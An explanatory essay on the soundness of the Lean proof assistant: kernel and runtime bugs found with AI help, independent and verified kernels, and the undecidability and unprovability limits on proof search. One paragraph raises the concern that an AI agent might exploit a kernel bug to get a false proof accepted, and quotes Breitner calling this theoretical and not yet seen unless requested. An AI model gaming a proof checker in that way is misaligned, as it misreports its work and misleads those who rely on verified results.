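*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to find bugs in a program verified in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and gave the rest to a Claude agent with standard bug-finding tools. For about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed a target huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. In 105 million runs, they found no memory errors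 in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it.

One bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime function for allocating arrays, which adds 24 bytes of overhead to the requested size. If the request is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to a small number, and the program then writes past the end of a tiny block of memory. The bug was in every version of Lean up to April 2026, so it also affected other programs that allocate byte arrays. The second bug was in lean-zip's parser for archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. The parser crashed because it tried to allocate as much memory as a file's header specified.

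No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled out the overflow, because the theorems model byte arrays as mathematical objects and the error was in the C++ code that implements them. The blogger compares the result to a 2011 study that found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a verified C compiler, but none in its verified optimisation passes. However, the fuzzers checked for crashes and memory errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about wrong output, which is what the theorem excludes.

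A runtime bug can also make a false proof look valid, since much of Lean is written in Lean. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes an error in Lean's low-level function for cutting up strings that made Lean 4.33.1 display check marks next to a few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ilunga found the bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review and stresses that the kernel's soundness was not at issue. Lean's developers fixed the bug in the first release candidate of version 4.34.0.

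### The kernel bugs of July and August 2026

The kernel has also had bugs. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's 2026 release notes, a malicious metaprogram (a program that runs inside Lean and constructs terms) could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already do the same damage in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

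The next bug did affect comparator, and it became public through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false, and the kernel accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. The release note for Lean 4.32.2, the version that contains the fix, is also dated 28 July 2026.

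The missing check concerned nested inductive types, which are data types that use themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of trees. The kernel translates such a type into simpler auxiliary types and checks those. If a type had a parameter that its constructors never used, the translation dropped the parameter and the kernel never checked it.

Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameters, but the old version did not verify the type name in a projection, an expression that takes one component out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this unrelated bug, and nanoda already had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concludes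 that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program, but that users have to keep both programs up to date.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel and found several other programming mistakes. Lean's developers fixed all of them, and nanoda caught every one. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, about the hunt for kernel bugs.

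An ordinary inhabitation search would probably never have triggered the Collatz bug. To trigger it, a metaprogram had to send the declaration of a new type directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have detected the error. Canonical declares no new types, and its terms go through Lean's normal front end.

A language model that writes whole Lean files has more freedom, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

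### The dispute over proof objects

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the Collatz episode to argue against Lean's whole design. In Lean, a proof is an object, a term that the system stores and checks. Paulson considers such objects unnecessary and prefers the design of LCF, a proof assistant from the 1970s. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes both designs. In an LCF-style system, theorems are values of a protected data type, and a program can obtain one only by calling a small set of trusted functions. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Each theorem is correct when the system creates it, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof.

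Paulson complains that proof objects use a lot of memory, and the largest ones do. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to the largest developments. This matters less for type inhabitation, because a solver outputs a term anyway and the terms are small. On problems that both tools solved, Norman and Avigad found that Canonical's proofs were on average 251 times shorter than those of Duper, another Lean prover.

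Paulson also wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam had found. This is evidence that a second checker helps, though Selsam was looking for bugs, and nanoda did not expose a false proof that anyone had relied on.

De Moura defends proof terms because they separate the kernel from everything else. After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting metaprogramming in Lean so that nobody could express the attack. De Moura calls this misguided because the elaborator, which turns source code into terms, is untrusted by design, and an attacker can bypass it. The kernel therefore has to reject bad terms by itself, in its own process, and proof terms make this possible because a program can pass them to it as data.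 The July bug that Hulin found supports this argument, since it was harmless when the kernel ran separately.

Paulson's other complaint, that Lean puts too much into the kernel, is harder to answer. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones. HOL Light and HOL4 instead derive inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation cannot cause a contradiction. Deriving them takes a lot of tedious work, but the Collatz bug could not have occurred in such a kernel. Paulson recommends these two systems to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the ultimate choice.

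### Independent and verified kernels

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by adding more checkers and proving some of them correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes `lake check`, a new command in version 4.35.0 that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, had 36 checkers by December 2026.

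Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche in Lean, together with a proof that it is consistent. The proof interprets Lean in set theory, with each type corresponding to a set and each term to an element. When con-leche accepts t : T, the element for t belongs to the set for T. The set for False is empty, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False.

Breitner had first tried a less ambitious approach, a variant of the nanoda checker designed to justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. If it simplified one expression to another, for example, it would also prove that the two stood for the same set. This worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, because the checker had to repeat the justification for every proof it checked, whereas a single proof about con-leche covers every possible run.

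A useful by-product of the abandoned checker is a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves the usual computation rules as ordinary theorems. This is close to the method Paulson recommends.

Con-leche is also fast: it executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Its proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but con-leche still depends on Lean's unverified compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. With Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, he proved that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug that makes con-leche accept a false proof is unlikely to exist in Rust as well, so running both checkers gives good protection.

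Some circularity remains, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If a kernel bug had let through a mistake in that proof, con-leche's guarantee would fail too.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a large common test for all these kernels. The table combines Sutherland's figures with *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities.

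| Kernel | Language | What is proved about it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | nothing | accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Rust | nothing | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | proof in progress | accepted all modules, five of them on a second run |
| con-leche | Lean | consistent, if a certain set theory is | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
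| con-ron | Rust | follows con-leche's algorithm | accepted |

The checkers in the joint statement ran on an exported copy of the proof. The copy contains no executable code, so a malicious metaprogram in the source files could not have interfered with the check.

### What a consistency proof has to assume

The proof about con-leche assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent formal theory can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs.

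Suppose Lean could prove, without extra assumptions, that con-leche never accepts a proof of False. If con-leche accepts every valid Lean proof, then Lean's type theory contains no proof of False, so Lean would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, Lean would then be inconsistent. The proof would be worthless, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. A useful consistency proof therefore needs an assumption that Lean cannot prove.

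For Lean, this assumption comes from set theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains the connection through a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who translated ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, into a type theory like Lean's. He also translated a version of that type theory back into ZFC with added axioms stating that inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to build from smaller sets by the usual methods. Type theory needs these cardinals because a universe has to contain every function type formed from its elements, and a set of inaccessible size is large enough to contain them all. ZFC alone cannot prove that inaccessible cardinals exist.

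The consistency proof therefore replaces trust in a program with trust in a mathematical assumption. If con-leche, running as its source code specifies, ever accepted a proof of False, then set theory with these cardinals would be inconsistent, which would be far more surprising than another kernel bug.

### When a kernel cannot finish

A sound kernel can still fail to certify a correct program. Suppose a function takes a vector of length 3 and the term supplies one of length 2 + 1. The kernel must check that the two types are definitionally equal. In many type theories every computation ends, so the kernel can reduce both types completely and compare the results. In others, no algorithm can decide definitional equality.

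Extensional identity types are one cause. In a type theory that has them, any proof that a equals b makes a and b definitionally equal, so the checker may use the equation without being told to. Martin-Löf's 1979 theory had this rule. Castellan, Clairambault and Dybjer (2017), in *Undecidability of Equality in the Free Locally Cartesian Closed Category (Extended Version)*, show with a short argument why it makes definitional equality undecidable. They assume a type o with two elements k and s, an operation written as a dot, and proofs of two equations:

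k · x · y = x

s · x · y · z = x · z · (y · z)

These are the laws of combinatory logic, a tiny programming language that can express every computable function. No algorithm can decide whether two of its programs, M and M′, are equal under these laws. Under the extensional rule, M and M′ are definitionally equal exactly when the laws make them equal, so no checker can give the right answer for every pair of programs. In a theory without the rule, the author of a proof has to write down the steps that lead from M to M′, and the checker only has to follow them.

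Lean does not have the extensional rule, but definitional equality is still undecidable in its ideal theory because of how Lean handles recursion. Lean accepts some recursive functions based on a proof that the recursion ends, and it treats all proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable. Under the ideal rules, such a function can always compute one more step as long as some termination proof is in scope, even if that proof is only a hypothesis and the hypothesis is false.

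In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, Carneiro describes how to encode the run of a Turing machine in definitional equality. A function counts upwards from 0 and returns a value at the first n for which the machine has halted within n steps. This function is legitimate under the false hypothesis that counting upwards always ends. Its result is definitionally equal to the value exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

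The kernel that people run uses a simpler test for equality. Carneiro (2022) distinguishes the ideal equality from the algorithm Lean approximately implements, which is decidable but not transitive, so it may accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. Weber, Commelin and colleagues (2024) discuss an example in which Lean rejects a direct proof that a recursive function returns 1 but accepts the proof if it goes through an intermediate expression.

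Floris van Doorn explains that the kernel rejects some valid proofs and that a user can always help it by adding a little more information, which is the usual remedy. He calls the problem incredibly rare and says he had never encountered it (van Doorn and Buzzard, 2019).

Time limits and missing features are more common obstacles. In the check of the Riemann hypothesis, five of the 175,187 modules hit lean4lean's default step limit because their proofs require the kernel to carry out a long computation. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the whole proof because they did not support one of its inductive types. The Lean Kernel Arena tests whether checkers accept bad proofs and whether they fail to accept good ones. According to its *sonanoda* page, that experimental checker rejects all 49 bad test proofs but accepts only 100 of the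 102 good ones.

Because definitional equality is undecidable under Lean's ideal rules, a solver that listed all terms and checked them one at a time could get stuck forever on a single wrong term. But Carneiro and colleagues mention a procedure that confirms every true definitional equality and may run forever on a false one. A solver could therefore run many checks side by side, giving each a few more steps in turn. It would eventually reach a correct term if one exists, so inhabitation remains semi-decidable.

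A checker also needs enough type information in the term. Dowek (2023), in *The Undecidability of Typability in the Lambda-Pi-Calculus*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether a term of a simple dependent type theory has a type in a given context when function inputs have no type annotations.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem. An instance is a list of pairs of words in the letters A and B. A solution is a non-empty sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, whose first words, joined in order, spell the same string as its second words. For the pairs (A, AB) and (BB, B), the first pair followed by the second is a solution, because the first words and the second words both spell ABB. Post proved that no algorithm can decide for every instance whether a solution exists.

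Dowek converts each instance into an unannotated term. Typing the term requires finding a type for a variable g, and the constraints force this type to encode a non-empty sequence of pairs. The term also passes two expressions built from g to the same function h, and their types agree only if the first words of the pairs, joined in order, form the same string as the second words. The term therefore has a type exactly when the instance has a solution. Typability is decidable if the context is empty, because the typable terms are the same as in simple type theory.

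Lean's kernel avoids this difficulty because its terms include the type of every function input. Canonical prints its programs without these annotations, but Lean can restore them from the type of the whole term. For example, if a goal has the type Vec α n → Vec α m → Vec α (m + n), the first two inputs must be vectors of lengths n and m. Canonical also writes out the induction predicate for every recursor, so Lean does not have to infer it.

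## Why no solver can settle every specification

Even with a perfect kernel and unlimited time, no solver can determine for every specification whether a suitable term exists. Norman and Avigad point to the theorems that types can encode, but a full proof requires encoding a specific problem that no algorithm can decide. The usual choice is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program stops on a given input.

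Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, gives a short proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem. Every program can be given a number. If the halting problem were solvable, some program h(m, x) would always return 1 if program m halts on input x and 0 if it doesn't. We could then write a program s that takes x, computes h(x, x), stops if the result is 0 and loops forever if the result is 1. This program also has a number, m. If s halts on input m, then h(m, m) is 1, so s loops forever. If s does not halt on m, then h(m, m) is 0, so s stops. Either way there is a contradiction, so h cannot exist.

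### Combinatory logic as a context

The laws of combinatory logic, which make definitional equality undecidable under the extensional rule, also give a short proof for inhabitation. Castellan and colleagues write them as a context, the list of typed symbols that a term may use. Over a base type o, the context is

```
k, s : o
_·_  : o → o → o
ax_k : (x y : o) → k · x · y = x
ax_s : (x y z : o) → s · x · y · z = x · z · (y · z)
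```

Let M and M′ be two combinatory terms built from k and s alone. They are convertible if one can get from M to M′ by applying the two laws, forwards or backwards, to any part of the term. Castellan and colleagues show that the type M = M′ has an inhabitant in this context exactly when M and M′ are convertible. This result does not depend on the extensional rule, and it also covers the weaker identity types of ordinary proof assistants.

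In one direction, a conversion can be copied into a proof step by step. For example, s · k · k · k converts to k in two steps, each of which is an instance of an axiom:

```
ax_s k k k     : s · k · k · k = k · k · (k · k)
ax_k k (k · k) : k · k · (k · k) = k
```

Transitivity of equality joins the two into a term of type s · k · k · k = k. Longer conversions may also need symmetry, to apply a law backwards, and the rule that replacing part of an expression with an equal one gives an equal expression. All three rules are provable for identity types.

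For the other direction, Castellan and colleagues build a model to rule out unexpected proofs. They interpret o as the set of combinatory terms, with convertible terms counted as one element. The symbols k, s and the dot have their obvious meanings, and both axioms hold because the two sides of each law are convertible. The identity type M = M′ has an element in the model only if M and M′ are the same element, and so convertible. Every term of the type theory denotes an element of its type in the model, so a term of type M = M′ can exist only if M and M′ are convertible. For instance, the type k = s has no inhabitant, because neither law applies to k or s alone and they are not connected by a longer chain of conversions either.

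Combinatory logic can express every computable function, so for every Turing machine there is a combinatory term M that converts to k exactly when the machine halts. A solver that could decide, for every such M, whether the type M = k has an inhabitant would therefore decide the halting problem.

### A run of a program as a term

Bezem and Springintveld (1996), in *A simple proof of the undecidability of inhabitation in λP*, do not use equality. They encode register machines in λP, the simplest theory with dependent types. A register machine stores natural numbers in a fixed number of registers and has only two kinds of instruction. The first adds 1 to a register. The second checks whether a register is zero and, if it is not, subtracts 1 from it and jumps to another instruction. These machines can compute every computable function.

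Their example has a single register x:

1. If x ≠ 0, subtract 1 and go to 4.
2. Add 1 to x.
3. If x ≠ 0, subtract 1 and go to 1.
4. Halt.

The program halts after one subtraction if x starts at 1 or more, but if x starts at 0, it loops forever, adding 1 and then subtracting it on each pass.

For each instruction i there is a predicate Pᵢ, where Pᵢ x is to be read as "the program halts if it starts at instruction i with x in the register". Each instruction then becomes one or two symbols in the context. Without an unused argument in two of the types, they are

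```
zero1 : P₂ 0 → P₁ 0
succ1 : (x : N) → P₄ x → P₁ (x + 1)
add2  : (x : N) → P₃ (x + 1) → P₂ x
zero3 : P₄ 0 → P₃ 0
succ3 : (x : N) → P₁ x → P₃ (x + 1)
halt4 : (x : N) → P₄ x
```

Given the goal P₁ 1, a solver can use only succ1. This leaves a hole of type P₄ 0, which halt4 fills, so the finished term is succ1 0 (halt4 0). The term records the run, with one symbol for each instruction. Given the goal P₁ 0, the solver has to use zero1, then add2, then succ3, and the remaining hole again has type P₁ 0.

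Bezem and Springintveld prove that, for every register machine, the program halts on input n exactly when P₁ n has an inhabitant. The machine is deterministic, so only one symbol fits each goal, and any normal-form term must follow the run from the first instruction to the last. The result also holds for the stronger dependent type theories that Dowek's method covers, including the Calculus of Constructions, because any λP statement provable in them is already provable in λP.

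In a language such as Lean, a programmer can state the same problem directly. Let `haltsWithin M n` be a function that runs machine M for n steps and returns true if M has stopped by then. This function always terminates, even if M does not. The specification is

```
def Halts (M : Machine) : Prop :=
  ∃ n : Nat, haltsWithin M n = true
```

If M halts after n steps, the pair ⟨n, rfl⟩ is an inhabitant of `Halts M`, which the kernel can check by running the machine. Conversely, an inhabitant shows that M halts, provided that the theory is sound, meaning that it proves no false statement. Consistency, the absence of a proof of False, is not enough. Suppose a machine searches for a contradiction in a consistent theory, and add to that theory the axiom that the machine halts. By Gödel's second theorem, the larger theory is still consistent, but it has an inhabitant of `Halts M` for a machine M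 that runs forever.

Types of this form can be very hard to settle. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a machine with 25 states that tests even numbers in turn and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The type `Halts M` for this machine has an inhabitant exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false.

### What a timeout shows

Inhabitation is semi-decidable, so a complete solver finds a term of every inhabited type. It cannot also stop on every empty type, because it would then decide the halting problem. Norman and Avigad's Canonical-min runs its search in a `while true` loop, and the user can supply a function that cancels the run.

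A solver could recognise some empty types. If no symbol fits a hole, that branch fails, and if every branch fails this way, the type is empty. In the register machine example, the solver could detect that P₁ 0 has reappeared as a step in its own proof and stop, since a shortest proof of a statement never contains another proof of it. But a program that keeps adding 1 to a register produces a new goal every time, and no algorithm can detect every such case.

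A solver also cannot compute, in general, when it is safe to stop searching. Suppose there were a computable function b such that every inhabited type of size n had an inhabitant of size at most b(n) that the kernel could check. A solver could then compute b(n), list the finitely many terms up to that size, and check them all. If none passed, the type would be empty. This would decide inhabitation, which is undecidable, so b cannot exist. (The argument assumes that checking always ends. Otherwise b would also have to limit the number of steps in the check, and the same reasoning applies.) *An Intuitionistic Glance at Primes* (2025) gives the corresponding proof for running times, showing that a computable upper limit on how long halting programs of each length run would make the halting problem decidable.

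A solver that stops after 2ⁿ seconds, or after any other computable time limit, will therefore fail to find a term for some inhabited types, so reaching the limit does not show that a type is empty.

For machines of a fixed size, though, it may be possible to prove a limit on how long a halting machine can run. The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is to find the largest number of steps that a halting machine with n states can take when it starts on a blank tape. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answer for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870, so a machine of that size that is still running after that many steps will never halt. But no algorithm can produce the limit for every size. The five-state limit came from a proof about every five-state machine, and *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains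 that each further value requires determining whether each machine of the next size halts.

The five-state case also shows that a short term can take a lot of computation to check. The proof that the record machine halts could be just ⟨47176870, rfl⟩, but the kernel would have to simulate all 47 million steps.

### Searching for a refutation at the same time

One fix is to run two searches in parallel, one for a term of type S and one for a term of type S → False. A term of type S → False turns any term of type S into a proof of False, so if such a term exists and the theory is consistent, S has no inhabitant. This helps with the faulty maximum program that returns the smaller number, because the second search can stop at a counterexample.

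The double search halts only if the theory settles S, meaning that S or S → False has an inhabitant. If a sound theory settled every S, then for any machine M one could run the double search on `Halts M` and read off whether M halts. Since no algorithm can do this, every sound theory leaves some S unsettled. (The theory must be able to describe machines, and an algorithm must be able to list its proofs, but both are true of the theories that proof assistants use.)

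Aaronson (2011), in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, assumes only consistency, not soundness. The argument, which also appears in a 1967 textbook by Stephen Kleene, replaces the halting problem with one that Aaronson calls consistent guessing. An algorithm must accept if a given machine accepts and reject if the machine rejects. If the machine runs forever, the algorithm must still answer, but it may either accept or reject.

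No algorithm can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine accepts that input. If one could, a program Q could take a machine's description, use the algorithm to determine whether that machine accepts its own description, and give the opposite answer. Q would always halt, so it would either accept or reject its own description. But it would have to accept if it rejects and reject if it accepts, which is impossible.

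A double search that always halted could solve consistent guessing by running on the statement "M accepts". If M accepts, its finite run provides a proof, and a consistent theory cannot also contain a refutation. If M rejects, its run provides a refutation, so there is no proof. If M runs forever, the problem allows either answer. No program can solve consistent guessing, so even a consistent theory with false axioms must leave some statement unsettled.

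In the combinatory logic context above, for example, neither k = s nor k = s → False has an inhabitant. The first has none because k and s are not convertible. The second has none because all the axioms also hold when o has only one element, which makes k and s equal, so the axioms cannot refute k = s. A search for an inhabitant of either type would run forever. A user can easily fix this by adding the assumption that k and s are different, but for a specification in a full proof assistant, the missing assumption may be much less obvious.

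### Correct programs without a proof

Undecidability and unprovability are different limits. Undecidability concerns an infinite family of questions that no single algorithm can answer. Any one yes-or-no question is trivially decidable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer. For example, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* mentions a 744-state machine that encodes the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the hypothesis, which five kernels have accepted, implies that this machine never halts, but the halting problem remains undecidable.

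Unprovability concerns one statement and one theory. A program can be correct while the theory has no proof of it, and then no amount of search in that theory will help. To construct one for Lean, list all possible derivations in Lean's type theory, with every typing rule written out so that checking a derivation always ends. Let `search n` return true if derivation number n is a valid proof of False, and false otherwise. The specification is that the search never succeeds:

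Spec f := ∀ n, f n = false

If Lean is consistent, `search` meets this specification. Lean can prove `search n = false` for any particular n by running the program. But a proof for all n at once would prove Lean's consistency within Lean, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent system. So `Spec search` is true but has no proof. If Lean is also sound, `Spec search → False` has no proof either, and the double search runs forever.

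Synthesizing a program from the same specification is trivial, because `fun n => false` meets it, with `fun n => rfl` as the proof. This function returns the same outputs as `search`. A solver can therefore avoid the program it can't prove correct if it gets to choose the program, but not if it has to verify one it is given.

A stronger theory can supply the missing proof. Breitner's consistency proof for con-leche does this for Lean's rules by assuming that a certain set theory is consistent. But the stronger theory cannot prove its own search program correct.

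Such programs can be small. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built a 7,910-state machine that runs forever if a certain strong set theory is consistent, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. They avoided a direct search for contradictions in ZFC because they expected it to need a huge number of states. Later machines do search directly and are much smaller. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, fell from 432 states to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026. ChatGPT helped find two of the machines, and Claude helped formalise the last three in Rocq. If ZF is sound, it cannot prove that the 215-state machine runs forever.

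Whether a machine can be proved to run forever depends on the choice of theory as much as on the machine's size. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a report of a 192-state machine, found with GPT-6 Astra, that halts exactly when New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. If this machine runs forever, New Foundations cannot prove it, but a stronger theory may be able to.

All these programs were designed to be unprovable, so they are not evidence that the specification of a sorting function or a file format will be unprovable too. Agents have already proved a substantial compression library correct in Lean. But if a solver has run for a week without a result, the user cannot tell from this whether the proof is long or does not exist.

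### What Rice's theorem forbids

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out a single verifier that takes any program and reports whether it meets a given specification. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof follows from the halting problem. Take the specification of the maximum, and for any machine M write this program:

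*On inputs a and b, run M until it halts. Then return the larger of a and b.*

The program computes the maximum if M halts and never returns if M runs forever, so a verifier that could tell these cases apart would decide whether M halts. The same construction works for any other property that a non-terminating program lacks. If a non-terminating program has the property, one can start from a program that lacks it and swap the verifier's "yes" and "no" answers.

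This proof relies on programs that may run forever, and total languages exclude them. But the restriction does not make verification decidable. Consider

```
def r (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if haltsWithin M a then a + b + 1 else max a b
```

This program always terminates. It returns the correct maximum if *M* has not halted within *a* steps, and a number that is too large if it has. It therefore meets its specification exactly when *M* runs forever. If *M* halts, testing can find the error, but only with an input *a* at least as large as the number of steps *M* takes.

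The example also shows why unlimited time would not be enough for the verifier. Suppose an algorithm could list exactly the correct programs of this form. Then one could decide whether M halts by running M while watching the list, since either M would halt or its program r would appear. Since halting is undecidable, no such algorithm exists. But an algorithm can list the programs r that have a correctness proof by going through all proofs. If the theory is sound, every program on that list is correct, so some correct r must be missing from it. Computational Complexity's *Turing Machines and Godel's Theorems* (2003) uses the same comparison between what an algorithm can list and what is true to derive Gödel's first theorem.

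Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always answers and is always right about every program, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. Blanchard and colleagues use deciders that can return UNKNOWN instead of HALT or NONHALT, each recognising a particular kind of endless behaviour. To settle the five-state Busy Beaver problem, the collaboration had to classify 181,385,789 machines, and in July 2024 it completed a Coq proof covering all of them. This was possible even though halting is undecidable in general, because the number of machines was finite and each one turned out to have a proof.

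A generator can also avoid the problem by producing only programs that come with a proof, as a synthesis solver does. For the specification of the maximum, this excludes every r without a proof, but the user loses nothing, because the simple comparison program computes the same function and has a proof.

### Functions that a total language leaves out

With other functions, the user does lose something. The computable functions that a total language cannot define include some that halt on every input.

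The proof is a diagonal argument, which Avigad gives in a general form. Take a total language such as Martin-Löf's type theory and list all its programs of type Nat → Nat as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. An algorithm can produce this list by going through all expressions and keeping those that type-check. Another algorithm, eval(i, x), can find program number i and run it on x. It always returns a result, because every program on the list halts. Now define

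d(x) = eval(x, x) + 1

The function d is computable and halts on every input, but it is not on the list. If d were p₇, for example, then d(7) would equal p₇(7), but d(7) is defined as p₇(7) + 1. The language cannot define eval either, because a programmer could then add 1 to its result to get d. A total language therefore cannot contain an evaluator for all its own programs.

Some of the missing functions grow extremely fast. Avigad also defines

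m(x) = max{p₀(x), p₁(x), …, pₓ(x)} + 1

For every i, m(x) > pᵢ(x) whenever x ≥ i, so m eventually exceeds every function that the language can define. Few people need such a function, but many programmers write evaluators.

Allowing more general recursion with termination proofs extends the language but does not remove the limit. Suppose a language accepts any program that comes with a proof, in some theory T, that it halts on every input. An algorithm can list these programs by going through the proofs in T, and the diagonal construction then produces another function d. If T's termination theorems are true, d halts on every input, but T cannot prove this for any program that computes d. Avigad explains that a person can see that d halts by assuming that T's termination theorems are true, which T cannot prove.

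A programmer can give the evaluator a step limit as an extra input and have it return "no answer" when it reaches the limit. This version always terminates, so the programmer can define it in a total language and prove that any answer it returns is correct.

Lean also lets programmers mark a function as `partial` so that they need not prove it terminates. Lean compiles and runs such a function but hides its definition from the kernel, so a user cannot prove theorems about its results in the usual way. Norman and Avigad used `partial` functions to write Canonical-min's type checker and search. No one can prove that the search as a whole terminates, because it runs forever on a type with no inhabitant.

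## How the cost of search limits program size

A complete solver eventually finds a term if one exists, but the search may take longer than its user can wait. Published tests of Canonical show roughly how large a term it can find in practice.

### The Natural Number Game and Lean's Prelude

The main test used the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which beginners prove elementary facts about addition, multiplication, powers and inequalities. Its 79 levels contain 74 different statements. For each statement, Norman and Avigad hand-picked the necessary premises, mostly theorems from earlier levels, and gave them to Canonical, Duper and Aesop. Canonical had 15 seconds per statement. Duper, which is strong on equations and first-order logic, ran in portfolio mode. Aesop, which searches for proofs by trying Lean's proof commands (tactics), ran with default settings.

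| World | Statements | Canonical | Duper | Aesop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Addition | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Implication | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Multiplication | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Advanced addition | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Powers | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Inequalities | 11 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Advanced multiplication | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 62 | 45 | 27 |

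Canonical's lead comes mainly from induction. Duper and Aesop are not designed for induction and solved no problem that needs it. Canonical solved 42 of the 43 statements in the first six worlds but only 20 of the 31 in the last three. The most common reason for failure was that the proof needed too many inductions. Several other problems have short proofs that Canonical missed because of the gap in its handling of recursors.

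Canonical failed on only one problem in the first six worlds, which was to rearrange a sum. One side of the equation adds eight variables, a to h, in a jumbled order with nested brackets, and the other adds them in alphabetical order. A person can prove this with one call to Lean's simplifier, but the version of Canonical tested could not call tactics. It had to build the proof from `Eq.rec`, the recursor for equality, which replaces one expression with an equal one. Each use needs a predicate that describes the surrounding expression and marks the place to change. The equation has 15 symbols on each side, so ten replacements can easily take a few hundred symbols. Duper, which has special support for equations, solved the problem.

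Norman and Avigad also tried Canonical on the first 50 statements of Lean's Prelude, the file that defines Lean's most basic notions, and it solved 46. Three failures came from a missing rule about structures and one from the recursor gap. When a statement defined a program, Canonical generated several terms, and the problem counted as solved if one of them was definitionally equal to the library's version. The type of if-then-else, for example, also allows a function that always returns the first branch, so a user without the library's version would have had to pick the right term from the list.

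### Forty refinements in a minute

Canonical found its 62 proofs from the game in 51 seconds total, and only nine took longer than a second. On those nine problems, Norman and Avigad measured an average of 23 million attempted refinements per second. About 2.1 million of these violated no constraint, and 1.2 million led to a partial term within the entropy limit, which the solver explored further. Canonical therefore tried about 19 head symbols for every partial term it explored. The constraints usually eliminated all but one or two of them, and the average branching factor was 1.6.

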